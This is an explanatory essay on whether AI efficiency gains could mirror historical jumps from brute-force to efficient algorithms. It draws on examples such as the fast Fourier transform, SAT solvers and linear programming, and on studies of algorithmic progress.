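# Do efficiency gains in AI resemble the shifts from brute force to efficient algorithms in other fields of computing?

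## The argument from other fields of computing, and the terms it needs

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Two algorithms can give the same answer but differ by a factor of thousands or millions in compute, the number of arithmetic operations a program performs. Brute force means using large amounts of compute instead of exploiting the problem's structure. In the strict sense, a brute-force program tries every candidate answer until one fits. In several fields of computing, programmers began with brute-force methods and later found algorithms that solved the same problems with far fewer operations.

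Present AI systems use a great deal of compute. To build a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers run an enormous body of text through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and nudge those numbers until the network predicts the text well. Researchers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some forecasters think that AI is still at the wasteful early stage that other fields have left behind. Spelled out, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

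1. In other fields of computing, brute-force methods gave way to far cheaper ones.
2. Present AI is brute force in the relevant sense.
3. Far cheaper methods for the same abilities exist.
4. Researchers can find those methods soon, and some will arrive as large jumps.

Therefore, forecasters should expect large efficiency jumps in AI.

A large jump is a single change of method that cuts the compute needed for a fixed capability at least tenfold within about a year. Ten improvements that each halve the compute reduce it about a thousandfold in total, but if they come one a year, none of them is a large jump.

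The premises don't all depend on each other. Someone can ignore the history of computing and still believe that there are methods that need less compute, because the human brain seems to be one. It is also possible to accept the history but doubt that it applies to AI. The argument also has to use "brute force" in the same sense throughout. If the historical programs tried every candidate, while AI developers merely use a lot of compute, then the shift away from exhaustive search is weak evidence about AI.

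### A name among a million

Suppose a program has to find one name in an unordered list of a million names. It has to check the entries one by one, which can take up to a million comparisons. No algorithm can avoid this, because any skipped entry could be the right one.

If the list is in alphabetical order, the program can look at the middle entry, check whether the wanted name comes before or after it, and discard the other half. Then it does the same with what remains. Every comparison halves the list, and 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is 1,048,576, so about 20 comparisons are enough for a million names. The search is this fast only because the list is ordered. "Exploiting structure" means using a property like this ordering to avoid work. Faster methods need not exist for every problem, because without some structure to exploit, nothing beats brute force.

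| Names in the list | Checking each entry (at most) | Halving a sorted list (about) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100x |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000x |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 33,000,000x |

The gain grows with the list because the running time of halving grows more slowly than that of checking each entry. For a list of *n* names, the time needed to check each entry grows in proportion to *n*, written O(*n*) in "big-O" notation. The time needed for halving grows with the logarithm of *n*, written O(log *n*). A gain that depends on the size of the problem is scale-dependent. Computation in AI also grows with the size of the input. In a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current LLMs, each word-piece of the input has to be compared with every other. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?*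 explains that doubling the input therefore roughly quadruples this part of the computation.

Big-O notation leaves out constant factors, the multipliers that stay the same at every input size. These depend on the programming language, the chip and how carefully the code was written. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, johnswentworth describes making a simulation of chemical reactions about a hundred times faster by rewriting it from Python into C, with some tweaks for speed. He no longer needed the supercomputer his professor had recommended. Such a gain is scale-invariant, meaning that the factor is the same for small and large simulations. Constant factors can also decide which method is faster in practice. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a simple algorithm often beats a sophisticated one even though its running time grows faster with input size, because the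 sophisticated one is faster only at sizes nobody needs.

The table leaves out the work of sorting the list, which takes roughly 20 million comparisons for a million names with a good method. Sorting isn't worthwhile for a single search, but each search of the sorted list needs so few comparisons that sorting first reduces the total work after about 20 searches. Doing a large computation once so that each later use needs little computation is called amortisation. Trained AI models work the same way, because training takes a large amount of computation and answering a question (called inference) takes little by comparison.

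### The same result for less

An efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed for the same result, so a 10x gain means using a tenth of the compute. In the list of names, "the same result" is clear because the program either finds the name or doesn't. AI systems can do a task better or worse, so researchers choose a score on a test and compare how much compute different methods need to reach it. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its newsletter Gradient Updates, uses the term "effective compute" for the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gain. With a 10x better method and the same amount of compute as before, a developer can reach a capability that would previously have needed ten times the compute.

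Efficiency comparisons can easily overlook the condition of equal performance. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* covers BDH-CQ, a small model from the company Pathway that solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning. According to Pathway, a lightweight OpenAI model scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost. Because the scores differ, that ratio could greatly overstate the real gain, since the last few points of performance often cost far more than the first. Route planning is an extreme case. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that comes within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, whereas the largest problem he cites as solved exactly has 85,900 cities.

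Even with performance held fixed, the measured efficiency gain of one method over another can vary. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho (2024) notes that it depends on the test and the score, and that the choice of score alone can change the estimated speed of progress by a factor of ten. Ho also asks whether to measure how much less compute the algorithms of 2024 need to match the results of 2020, or how much more the algorithms of 2020 would need to match the results of 2024. The table of names shows why these two measures can differ. If gains grow with scale, the same change of method gives a much larger gain at the new, large size than at the old, small one.

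Efficiency gains in training a model and in running it also need to be measured separately. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, examines three published estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves. The estimates seem to agree, but he finds that two concern the compute for training and one the compute for running a finished model. He attributes most of the gain in running to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model takes less compute to run, but developers must first train the large one.

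### Who has argued for what

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, comes closest to the argument set out above. He uses "hardware overhang" to mean that there is enough compute for some ability but the algorithms are not yet good enough to produce it. From an experiment in which he ran a modern chess program at the speed of old machines, he forecast that future algorithms will likely use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently. He recognizes that applying the chess result to other fields is an extrapolation. He wanted to see the test repeated on voice and image recognition, and he suspected that chess programs on slow machines were already running into diminishing returns. His forecast also doesn't specify how fast the gains will come, so a thousandfold gain spread over many years would fit it.

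johnswentworth's stories support the premise about other fields, and partly support the premise that methods needing less computation exist. In one, a program in a widely used software library had to count which English words appear opposite which French words in translated sentences. It searched all 100,000 sentence pairs for each of some 900 million possible word pairs. Going through the sentences once and counting only the word pairs that occur in them cut about 90 trillion operations to 10 million. The original method was brute force in the strict sense, and he points to the library's wide use in reply to anyone who assumes that such waste must be rare. He reckons that a useful improvement in growth rate tends to make a program more than a thousand times faster. But he doesn't forecast such an improvement for AI, and observes that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks,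 had gone about ten years without one.

Other writers argue from the brain. In *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* (2021), the pseudonymous forum author lsusr predicted that no amount of data or scale would let the neural networks of the day outcompete people in every domain. His reason was that the brain runs a radically different learning algorithm, which he predicted would fit into a handful of scientific papers. When a reader asked how sure he was, he answered "at least 10%". In the sequel, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, he gives better than even odds that a start-up could run the algorithm on ordinary hardware, though he admits that his claim about the handful of papers is gut instinct.

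Byrnes (2025) makes the boldest recent version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects researchers to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack, and guesses that a human-level system built on it would need 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022, perhaps no more than one gaming graphics card provides. He also expects the advance to be abrupt, with roughly 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and systems far beyond human ability. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where a lot of money is at stake. In his 2026 essay, though, he leans towards the view that machine-learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their general approach allows, which would leave little room to improve present methods. The large jump he expects therefore depends on a change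 of approach, and his main evidence for it is the human cortex rather than the history of algorithms.

Some people accept only one of the argument's premises. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the AI methods of the preceding decade as "brute-force" and expected researchers to turn to other approaches, but thought gains in hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up fully for slower growth in compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) studied other areas of computing with the future of AI in mind. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. This supports the premise about other fields but weakens the case for large jumps.

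The best-known opposing view comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*. As Nielsen quotes him, Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers who built in human knowledge of a problem repeatedly lost to those who relied on search and learning with ever more compute. If Sutton is right, AI has tended to move towards heavy computation and away from hand-made shortcuts, the reverse of what the comparison with other fields would lead us to expect. The two views are partly compatible, because a general learning method can itself come to need less compute, and johnswentworth thinks people misread Sutton when they take him to mean that algorithms hardly matter.

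### Compute, data, energy and money

Claims about "efficient" AI often concern something other than compute. lsusr's main complaint is that neural networks need far more training data than people do. Two start-ups are working on this problem. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Flapping Airplanes estimates that people learn from data 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more efficiently than current models, and Core Automation aims to build models that need 100 times less data. Learning from less data wouldn't necessarily take less compute, since a program can go over a small body of text thousands of times, and a method that learns more from each example may do more arithmetic per example.

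Energy use depends on the machine as well as the method. In *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, Shepherd (2026) describes an image generator for a new kind of chip in which oscillating elements replace ordinary transistor circuits. If the claim holds, the saving comes from different physics rather than a shorter procedure. The saving is still theoretical because the company, Unconventional AI, has run the model only on a software simulation of its chips, as Inc. Russia notes. The brain's power draw of about 20 watts is likewise a measure of energy use, not of how many operations the brain performs.

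A fall in the cost of training can combine several kinds of improvement. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. By his rough estimate, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 and better use of the chips for another 2.5. Neither reduces the number of operations, so only the remaining factor of about 40, from better learning methods and better data, could count as an efficiency gain in compute.

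### What a forecaster would do with it

Hardware improves at a fairly steady pace, so a forecaster who knows how much compute a capability needs can estimate when it will become affordable. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI figure of 30% more operations per dollar each year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall in cost takes about 26 years. A method 1,000 times more efficient would bring the same fall on existing hardware, cutting the cost of a $1 billion training run to $1 million. If the argument from other fields holds, forecasts based only on the hardware trend could predict capabilities decades too late.

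Cheaper training also increases the number of people who can build a system. In Epoch AI's example, a model is good enough to help novices make biological weapons. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls fast, the novices can afford to train such a model themselves soon after the leading laboratories have one. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors could train his hypothetical system, so he thinks government oversight of giant data centres would help only a little. If only running costs fell, training would stay with the few firms that can pay for it, but each chip they own would run more copies of the trained system, which is one of the dangers that LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes.

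## How often brute-force algorithms have been replaced, and by how much

Testing whether efficient algorithms have replaced brute force across computing requires a sample of problems that weren't chosen because their algorithms had improved. People who make this claim are usually thinking of a few striking examples. In 2010, the US president's council of science advisers wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers, which are programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints.

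### What happened to 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson, both at MIT, took their sample of problems from textbooks. They compared the courses of 20 leading universities to choose 11 areas of computer science, then picked one textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s. This gave them 57 books, since some areas had no textbooks in the early decades. They included a problem if a textbook discussed it and at least one research paper dealt with it. The second condition excluded puzzles that exist only to teach students. They then traced the algorithms for each problem through more than 1,137 research papers and grouped all algorithms that solve the same problem into a "family". For example, sorting a list by comparing pairs of items is a family with 18 members. The study covers 113 families, with an average of eight algorithms each.

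They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time (the time it takes on the least favourable input) grows more slowly with the size of the problem. They didn't count rewriting a program in a faster language or spreading the same work over more processors, and they left out algorithms that give approximate answers. By this strict standard, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

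The maximum subarray problem is one of the families in which faster algorithms completely replaced brute force. The problem, which comes up in genetics, is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a row of *n* numbers, some of them negative. The brute-force method tries every possible start and end and adds up the numbers in between, which takes time proportional to *n*³. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with this method and soon reduced the time to *n*². Michael Shamos then reduced it to *n* log *n*, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that goes through the row once, in time proportional to *n*. For a million numbers, that is a trillionfold gain in five years, ignoring constant factors. No algorithm can have a better growth rate, because a program has to read every number at least once.

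Sherry and Thompson say that the first algorithm in a family was "often" brute force, but they don't count how often. They also use the term for any straightforward but inefficient method, not only for trying every candidate. The closest figure in their data is the 31% of families whose first algorithm took exponential time, meaning that each added item multiplies the work. For example, a program that tries every subset of *n* items has 2ⁿ subsets to try, or about 10³⁰ for 100 items. Another 50% of families started with times such as *n*² or *n*³, and the remaining 19% started at *n* log *n* or better, which left little room for improvement.

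Sherry and Thompson measured how much each algorithm family had improved by comparing its first algorithm with the best one known. They converted the gain to a yearly rate and compared it with the growth in processor speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
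| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% per year. The 14% had an exponential speed-up, typically because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one took polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the problem size *n*. No hardware improvement could have matched this. But 31% of all families began in exponential time, so fewer than half of those can have moved out of it.

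The yearly rates make progress look smoother than it was, because algorithms improved in large, rare steps, unlike hardware, which improved steadily. An algorithm family that became a thousand times faster in one year and did not improve in the other 49 would average 15% per year over the half-century, the same as the median family at a problem size of one million. For problems that did improve, the record fits the idea of sudden gains, though the waits for them were long and unpredictable.

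Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers found the first algorithms for 23 new families and improved 34% of the families they already had. In the 2010s, only 7% of families improved, according to *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021). Sherry and Thompson suggest that progress slowed because some algorithms could not get any better, researchers had already found the easy improvements, or attention had moved to approximate methods.

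Gains in memory use have been rarer still. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied an extended list of 118 families and found that nearly 80% had made no such gain since their first algorithm. In 17% of the families, programmers must now choose between an algorithm that saves time and one that saves memory. This choice matters because fetching data from memory can take longer than the arithmetic itself.

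### The fast Fourier transform

The fast Fourier transform is a standard example of a method that needs less computation to get the same answer. A Fourier transform takes *n* measurements, such as the air pressure at *n* moments of a sound recording, and calculates how strongly each of *n* frequencies is present. The strength of one frequency is a sum over all *n* measurements, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the frequency. Computing all *n* sums directly takes *n*² multiplications.

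The faster method separates the even-numbered measurements from the odd-numbered ones and transforms each half separately. Each half has *n*/2 measurements and takes (*n*/2)² multiplications, so the two together take *n*²/2. Combining the halves takes only about *n* more operations, because the weights repeat in a regular pattern that lets frequencies *k* and *k* + *n*/2 be computed from the same two results, one from each half. The program multiplies the odd half's result by a weight, then adds the product to the even half's result to get frequency *k* and subtracts it from that result to get frequency *k* + *n*/2.

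The program can keep splitting the halves in the same way until each piece is a single measurement, which needs no work. With 8 measurements, the direct method takes 64 operations. One split leaves two transforms of 4 measurements at 16 operations each, plus 8 operations for combining, which makes 40. A second split brings the total to 32, and a third brings it to 24, which consists of three rounds of combining at 8 operations each. In general, there are log₂ *n* rounds of about *n* operations, so the total is about *n* log₂ *n*.

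| Measurements (*n*) | Direct method (*n*²) | Fast method (*n* log₂ *n*) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 24 | 2.7x |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100x |
| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 1.1 trillion | 21 million | 52,000x |
| 1,073,741,824 (2³⁰) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 32 billion | 36 million x |

The gain grows with the size of the problem, as it does with the sorted list of names. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson put the gain at 15 times for 100 items and about 4 million times for 100 million items.

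The method's history also makes the jump hard to date. *An Algorithm for the Machine Calculation of Complex Fourier Series* (Cooley and Tukey, 1965) presented it as a procedure for computers and credited earlier work by the statistician I. J. Good. Rockmore (2000), in *The FFT*, traces the idea to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who was calculating the orbits of asteroids by hand more than a century before Cooley and Tukey. Rockmore thinks the amount of manual work ahead gave Gauss a good reason to look for a shortcut. The apparently sudden gain in computing came partly from an old idea that became useful once there were machines and large data sets to apply it to.

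### Where the search ends

For some problems, mathematicians can prove that no algorithm can beat a certain limit, called a lower bound. The proof for sorting by comparison is short. A list of *n* names can start out in *n*! orders, where *n*! is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Comparing two names has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. To get down to a single order, a program therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons, a number that grows in proportion to *n* log *n*.

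For a million names, the limit is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces of the list and then merges them, takes at most about 19 million. No future method that sorts by comparison can therefore reduce merge sort's worst-case number of comparisons by as much as 3%.

Liu collected the lower bounds for all 113 families to find out whether they explain the slowdown since the 1970s. In 64% of the families, the growth rate of the best algorithm already matches the lower bound. In another 15%, the remaining gap is smaller than a factor of *n*, and often only a logarithm. More than three-quarters of these problems are therefore at or near the best possible growth rate, which supports the idea that progress slowed because much of the work was finished. (A later paper from the same MIT group puts the share of optimal problems lower, at around half.)

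An optimal algorithm can still be very slow. For about a fifth of Liu's families, the best algorithm takes exponential time and the lower bound is also exponential. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Many of these bounds depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, no exact algorithm can solve these problems in polynomial time in the worst case, so not every slow method will eventually be replaced by a fast one.

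But a lower bound applies only to the problem as stated, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists several ways around one. The proof for sorting assumes that the program can only compare items. If the items are whole numbers from a limited range, a program can use their digits to place them directly, in time proportional to *n*. Programmers can also accept a bad worst case in return for speed on ordinary inputs. Quicksort, another sorting method, can take time proportional to *n*² on some lists, but it usually runs faster than merge sort.

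Matrix multiplication is disappointing for a different reason. There is plenty of room for improvement in theory, but programmers have hardly been able to use it. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and most of the arithmetic in neural networks consists of multiplying such grids. The textbook method takes *N*³ multiplications for two *N*-by-*N* grids. The only general lower bound that Liu lists is about *N*² steps, which a program needs just to read the numbers.

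In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found that two grids of numbers can be multiplied by cutting each into four blocks and doing seven multiplications of blocks, where the textbook method uses eight. His method needs more additions. A program can apply the same trick to the blocks and then to the blocks within them, saving an eighth of the multiplications each time. For grids with *N* = 1,024 rows and columns, it can do this ten times before it reaches single numbers. This reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of only (8/7)¹⁰, or about 3.8, and the extra additions offset part of that saving.

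By 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had brought the growth rate down to about *N* to the power 2.376, which would mean a 76x gain at *N* = 1,024 if constant factors didn't matter. But the constant factors are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no actual implementation. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, johnswentworth jokes that such methods might be the fastest for matrices with as many entries as there are atoms in the universe.

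If this were typical, Sherry and Thompson's figures would be badly inflated, since the figures ignore constant factors. To check, the two researchers used the original papers to count the steps of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The gains were almost the same with and without the constant factors, though matrix multiplication appears to be an exception. They caution that the algorithms they couldn't count may be the complicated ones with large constants.

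### Faster code for the same arithmetic

Much of the speed-up that programmers see in daily work is unrelated to how running time grows with input size. johnswentworth multiplied two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices in two ways. A simple Python program, with three loops that follow the textbook definition, took 130 to 140 seconds. NumPy, a widely used library of optimised routines, took about 40 milliseconds, making it more than 3,000 times faster.

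The textbook method needs a billion multiplications at this size, and NumPy probably does about as many, since johnswentworth doubts that Strassen's trick contributes much. NumPy does them faster, raising the rate from roughly 7 million per second to 25 billion. It runs compiled code and orders the work so that the next numbers are already in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. The user's waiting time falls 3,000-fold, but the compute, counted in arithmetic operations, hardly changes. AI developers already rely on optimised matrix routines of this kind, so they can't get this gain again.

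Some of his other stories do involve fewer operations. Facebook published a method for estimating how close a user is to each friend, whose running time grew with the fourth power of the number of friends. He reduced this to the square, a speed-up of about 250,000x for someone with 500 friends. Adding an index to a database, so that a query can go straight to the matching entries, often makes queries thousands of times faster. His rule of thumb that useful improvements in growth rate bring speed-ups of 1,000x or more is a little too generous, since the fast Fourier transform brings only 100x for 1,000 measurements.

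These stories also differ from what Sherry and Thompson measured, because adding a database index brings neglected code up to a standard other programmers already know, while they tracked the best algorithm known to anyone, which improves much less often. johnswentworth's experience is good evidence of waste in ordinary software. Whether AI training is equally wasteful depends on how closely people have looked for waste, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has far more reason to look than the volunteers who maintain a free library.

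### Which problems people remember

Famous examples are a poor guide to how common large gains are. Engineering students learn the fast Fourier transform because it worked so well. People discussing progress in computing rarely mention problems whose first algorithm is still the best, because those problems are less interesting. Estimates based on famous examples therefore tend to overstate the usual gain.

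Grace acknowledged this problem in her study of six domains. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her advice to treat her estimates as "optimistic". Problems that are improving fast attract attention, and problems with a good measure of progress probably improve faster than others. The people who report progress may also have motives for making it look large.

Sherry and Thompson reduce this bias by using textbooks, though not completely. Their list contains many problems whose algorithms never improved, which a list of famous successes would leave out. But textbook writers probably prefer problems with interesting solutions. A fast algorithm can also make a problem important, because people start to use it for things that were previously out of reach. The share of problems with no improvement could therefore be higher than one half among all the problems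 that programmers face. Liu points out that textbook problems are also likely to be well studied, so researchers have had time to bring their algorithms close to the limits. Less familiar problems may have more room for improvement.

The most serious restriction for a comparison with AI is that every problem on the list has an exact right answer. Sherry and Thompson excluded problems such as finding the edges of objects in an image, because even in theory nobody can say precisely which answer is correct. Writing an essay and holding a conversation have no exact right answer either, so Sherry and Thompson's figures describe a different kind of problem from much of what people now use AI for.

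### When an approximate answer is enough

In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected 332 approximation algorithms for the same 118 problems that Rome and colleagues used. An approximation algorithm may give a slightly wrong answer, but it comes with a proof of how far that answer can be from the correct one. For the travelling salesman problem, the exact solution for 85,900 cities that Gwern cites took 136 years of processor time. An approximation algorithm can handle 100,000 cities in minutes, with a guarantee that its route is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

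Only about 20% of the problems that Li and colleagues studied have benefited from approximation. When they calculated the speed-up over the best exact algorithm at particular sizes and error levels, 85 to 90% of the problems showed no noticeable gain. Most of the others gained either very little or an enormous amount. Of the problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm for an exact answer, between a quarter and a third have one for an approximate answer. Approximation also raises the share of problems that a program can solve in time proportional to *n* from 35% to 43%. Relaxing the limit from a constant error to any reasonable error moved only one problem to a faster class.

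Approximation therefore largely preserves the pattern Sherry and Thompson found, with a few problems transformed and most unchanged. Li and colleagues think this should make people sceptical about deep learning. A neural network of a given size performs a fixed number of operations, or a multiple of that number if it works through a problem in steps. Exact answers to hard problems take more and more operations as the problems grow, so beyond some size the network can only approximate. The researchers argue that if few textbook problems have good approximations with a guarantee, there is little reason to expect neural networks to find good ones for everything.

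The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it look. Only 28 of the 118 problems had an approximation algorithm that met the study's criteria, and the other 90 count as having gained nothing. Some of those 90 are yes-or-no questions, for which "nearly right" has no clear meaning, and hardly anyone had tried to approximate some of the others. The study also left out methods whose error nobody has analysed, which can work very well. For example, Gwern's near-perfect tour of 1.9 million cities is far shorter than a guarantee of 1.5 times the shortest route would require. A neural network also has no guarantee, but it can be useful if it does well on the inputs people actually give it. Li and colleagues have better support for their narrower warning that a learned approximation may be less robust than the algorithm it replaces, because without a guarantee users can't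 tell how large the error will be on an unusual input.

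## Old and new programs compared: satisfiability, optimisation and chess

Counting an algorithm's steps shows how its running time grows with the size of the input, but speed in practice depends on the whole program and the machine that runs it. A time-leap experiment compares the gains from better software with those from better hardware. Researchers run an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old machine, then see which pair does better. If the new program on the old machine does better, software improved more than hardware over the period.

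*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) traces the idea to a thought experiment by Sebastian Stiller about optimisation software. Researchers and hobbyists have tried it, or something close to it, on programs that solve logical puzzles, find the best plan under constraints, or play chess. These programs all search through huge numbers of possibilities, so they also show what can replace brute force when a program can't avoid searching.

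### Satisfiability: recording why a search failed

A satisfiability (SAT) problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. A program called a solver must find values that meet every condition or prove that no such values exist. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so trying them all becomes impractical beyond a few dozen variables.

Backtracking search skips most of the combinations. The solver sets one variable, works out which other values this forces, and then sets another. When it reaches a contradiction, it returns to its latest choice and tries the opposite value. A contradiction after three choices rules out every combination that begins with those three, however many variables remain. Backtracking was the leading method in the early 1990s among solvers that can also prove there is no solution.

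Backtracking search wastes work when its latest choice had nothing to do with the contradiction. Suppose a solver drawing up an exam timetable starts by putting maths on Monday. It makes 20 yes-or-no choices about other subjects and then reaches physics, which has two possible slots. With maths on Monday, neither slot works. The solver changes the last of the 20 choices, reaches physics again and fails for the same reason. In the worst case it repeats this for all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations.

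A solver with clause learning traces the contradiction back through the forced values and finds that maths on Monday was enough to produce it. It adds a new condition (a "clause") that rules out maths on Monday, then goes straight back to that choice, skipping the 20 irrelevant ones. As long as the solver keeps the clause, no later part of the search can fail for that reason. Solvers of this kind became dominant in the late 1990s.

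The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a backtracking solver and a clause-learning solver in the same plain style, without hardware-specific tricks, so they are useful for comparing the algorithms themselves. Fichte and colleagues ran both on 200 problems, using a 2019 machine and allowing 900 seconds per problem. The backtracking solver solved 4 and the clause-learning solver solved 98. When another program simplified the problems first, they solved 45 and 104, so simplification made up for much of the backtracking solver's disadvantage.

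The speedup on a single problem could be enormous. Grace reproduces timings collected by João Marques-Silva in which a 1994 solver took 311 seconds on one problem and a 1996 solver with clause learning took 0.02 seconds, about 15,000 times less. She notes that he chose his problems to illustrate fast progress and that it's unclear whether all the solvers ran on the same machine. Every solver from 1994 to 2008 failed on another problem in the same collection.

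Clause learning can still take exponential time on the worst inputs, so it wouldn't count as an improvement in a study of worst-case growth rates, such as Sherry and Thompson's. It succeeds on the problems people want to solve in practice. Fichte and colleagues say there is no good theoretical understanding of these practical effects.

### Twenty years of solvers on two machines

For their time-leap experiment, Fichte and colleagues chose three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one was a server bought in 2019. The team used the same 200 problems and 900-second limit throughout. Finding working copies of the old programs took some effort. The source code of one was apparently lost, and another would no longer run on any recent system.

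| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers of 1996–2003 | 37, 48 and 73 | 71, 76 and 93 |
| Solvers of 2016–2019 | 77, 98 and 106 | 188, 190 and 195 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved an average of 94 problems, slightly more than the average of 80 for the old solvers on the new machine. But both teams solved 124 if we count every problem that at least one of a team's solvers managed. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

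That conclusion covers only the years after the biggest change, clause learning, because all three old solvers already used it. The researchers also tried three other old solvers but left them out because the best of them solved fewer than 20 problems, even on the new machine. If the old team had been made up of those solvers, software would have won easily.

The choice of problems probably brought the result closer to a tie. Fichte and colleagues rejected a 1992 collection because a modern solver finished almost all of its problems in under a second each, and they rejected many recent competition problems because these were too large for the old machine. This left a middle range of problems that both teams had a chance of solving. They also excluded solvers that spread the work over many processors, so the test leaves out some of the hardware gains since 1999.

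Replacing only the machine raised the average number of problems solved from 53 to 80, and replacing only the solvers raised it to 94. Replacing both raised it to 191, far more than the two separate gains combined. Part of this may come from how difficulty is distributed across the 200 problems, and new solvers may also suit new machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, was the best of the six programs on the new machine but the worst of the three modern ones on the old machine. The researchers suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Among the old programs, Grasp solved only 3 more problems on a machine 20 years newer, while siege solved 56 more. The benefit of a faster machine therefore depends on the program, which makes it hard to divide the progress neatly between hardware and software.

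After the switch to clause learning, yearly progress was modest. Grace compared the best times for 189 problems that appeared in consecutive solver competitions between 2007 and 2011, when the hardware hardly changed, and found that they fell by about 19% a year. Times improved more on harder problems, by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds and 9% for those that had taken less than a second.

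### Where the 43-million-fold claim comes from

A count of solved problems doesn't show how many times faster a program has become. Speedup figures do exist for optimisation software, including the most quoted one in this debate. It concerns linear programming, which finds the best plan when the costs and limits are simple sums, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the machines it has. brianpeiris, in *Algorithms Rule Performance*, quotes the 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, which credits the mathematician Martin Grötschel with observing that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

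The measurement behind the claim appears in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017), a set of slides by Robert Bixby, a developer of optimisation software. Bixby ran several versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on a single planning problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version on a then-modern 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished after 29.8 days. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours on the same machine, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds.

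The software factor of about 43,500 is therefore a real measurement, with the hardware held fixed. The 82-year figure is an extrapolation, since nobody ran the problem on a 1988 computer. Multiplying the measured 29.8 days by 1,000 gives about 82 years, so the 1,000 is apparently an estimate of how much slower the old machines were.

The claim rests on only one problem, which Grace thinks was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". Other problems gained far less. The slides *Real Time Applications* (2009) give times for a next-day planning problem with about 200,000 variables. The 1988 version of CPLEX needed more than 40 hours, the 1994 version 18 minutes and the 2004 version 12 minutes. CPLEX sped up by more than 130x in the first six years, mostly from a different way of carrying out the standard method, and by 1.5x in the next ten.

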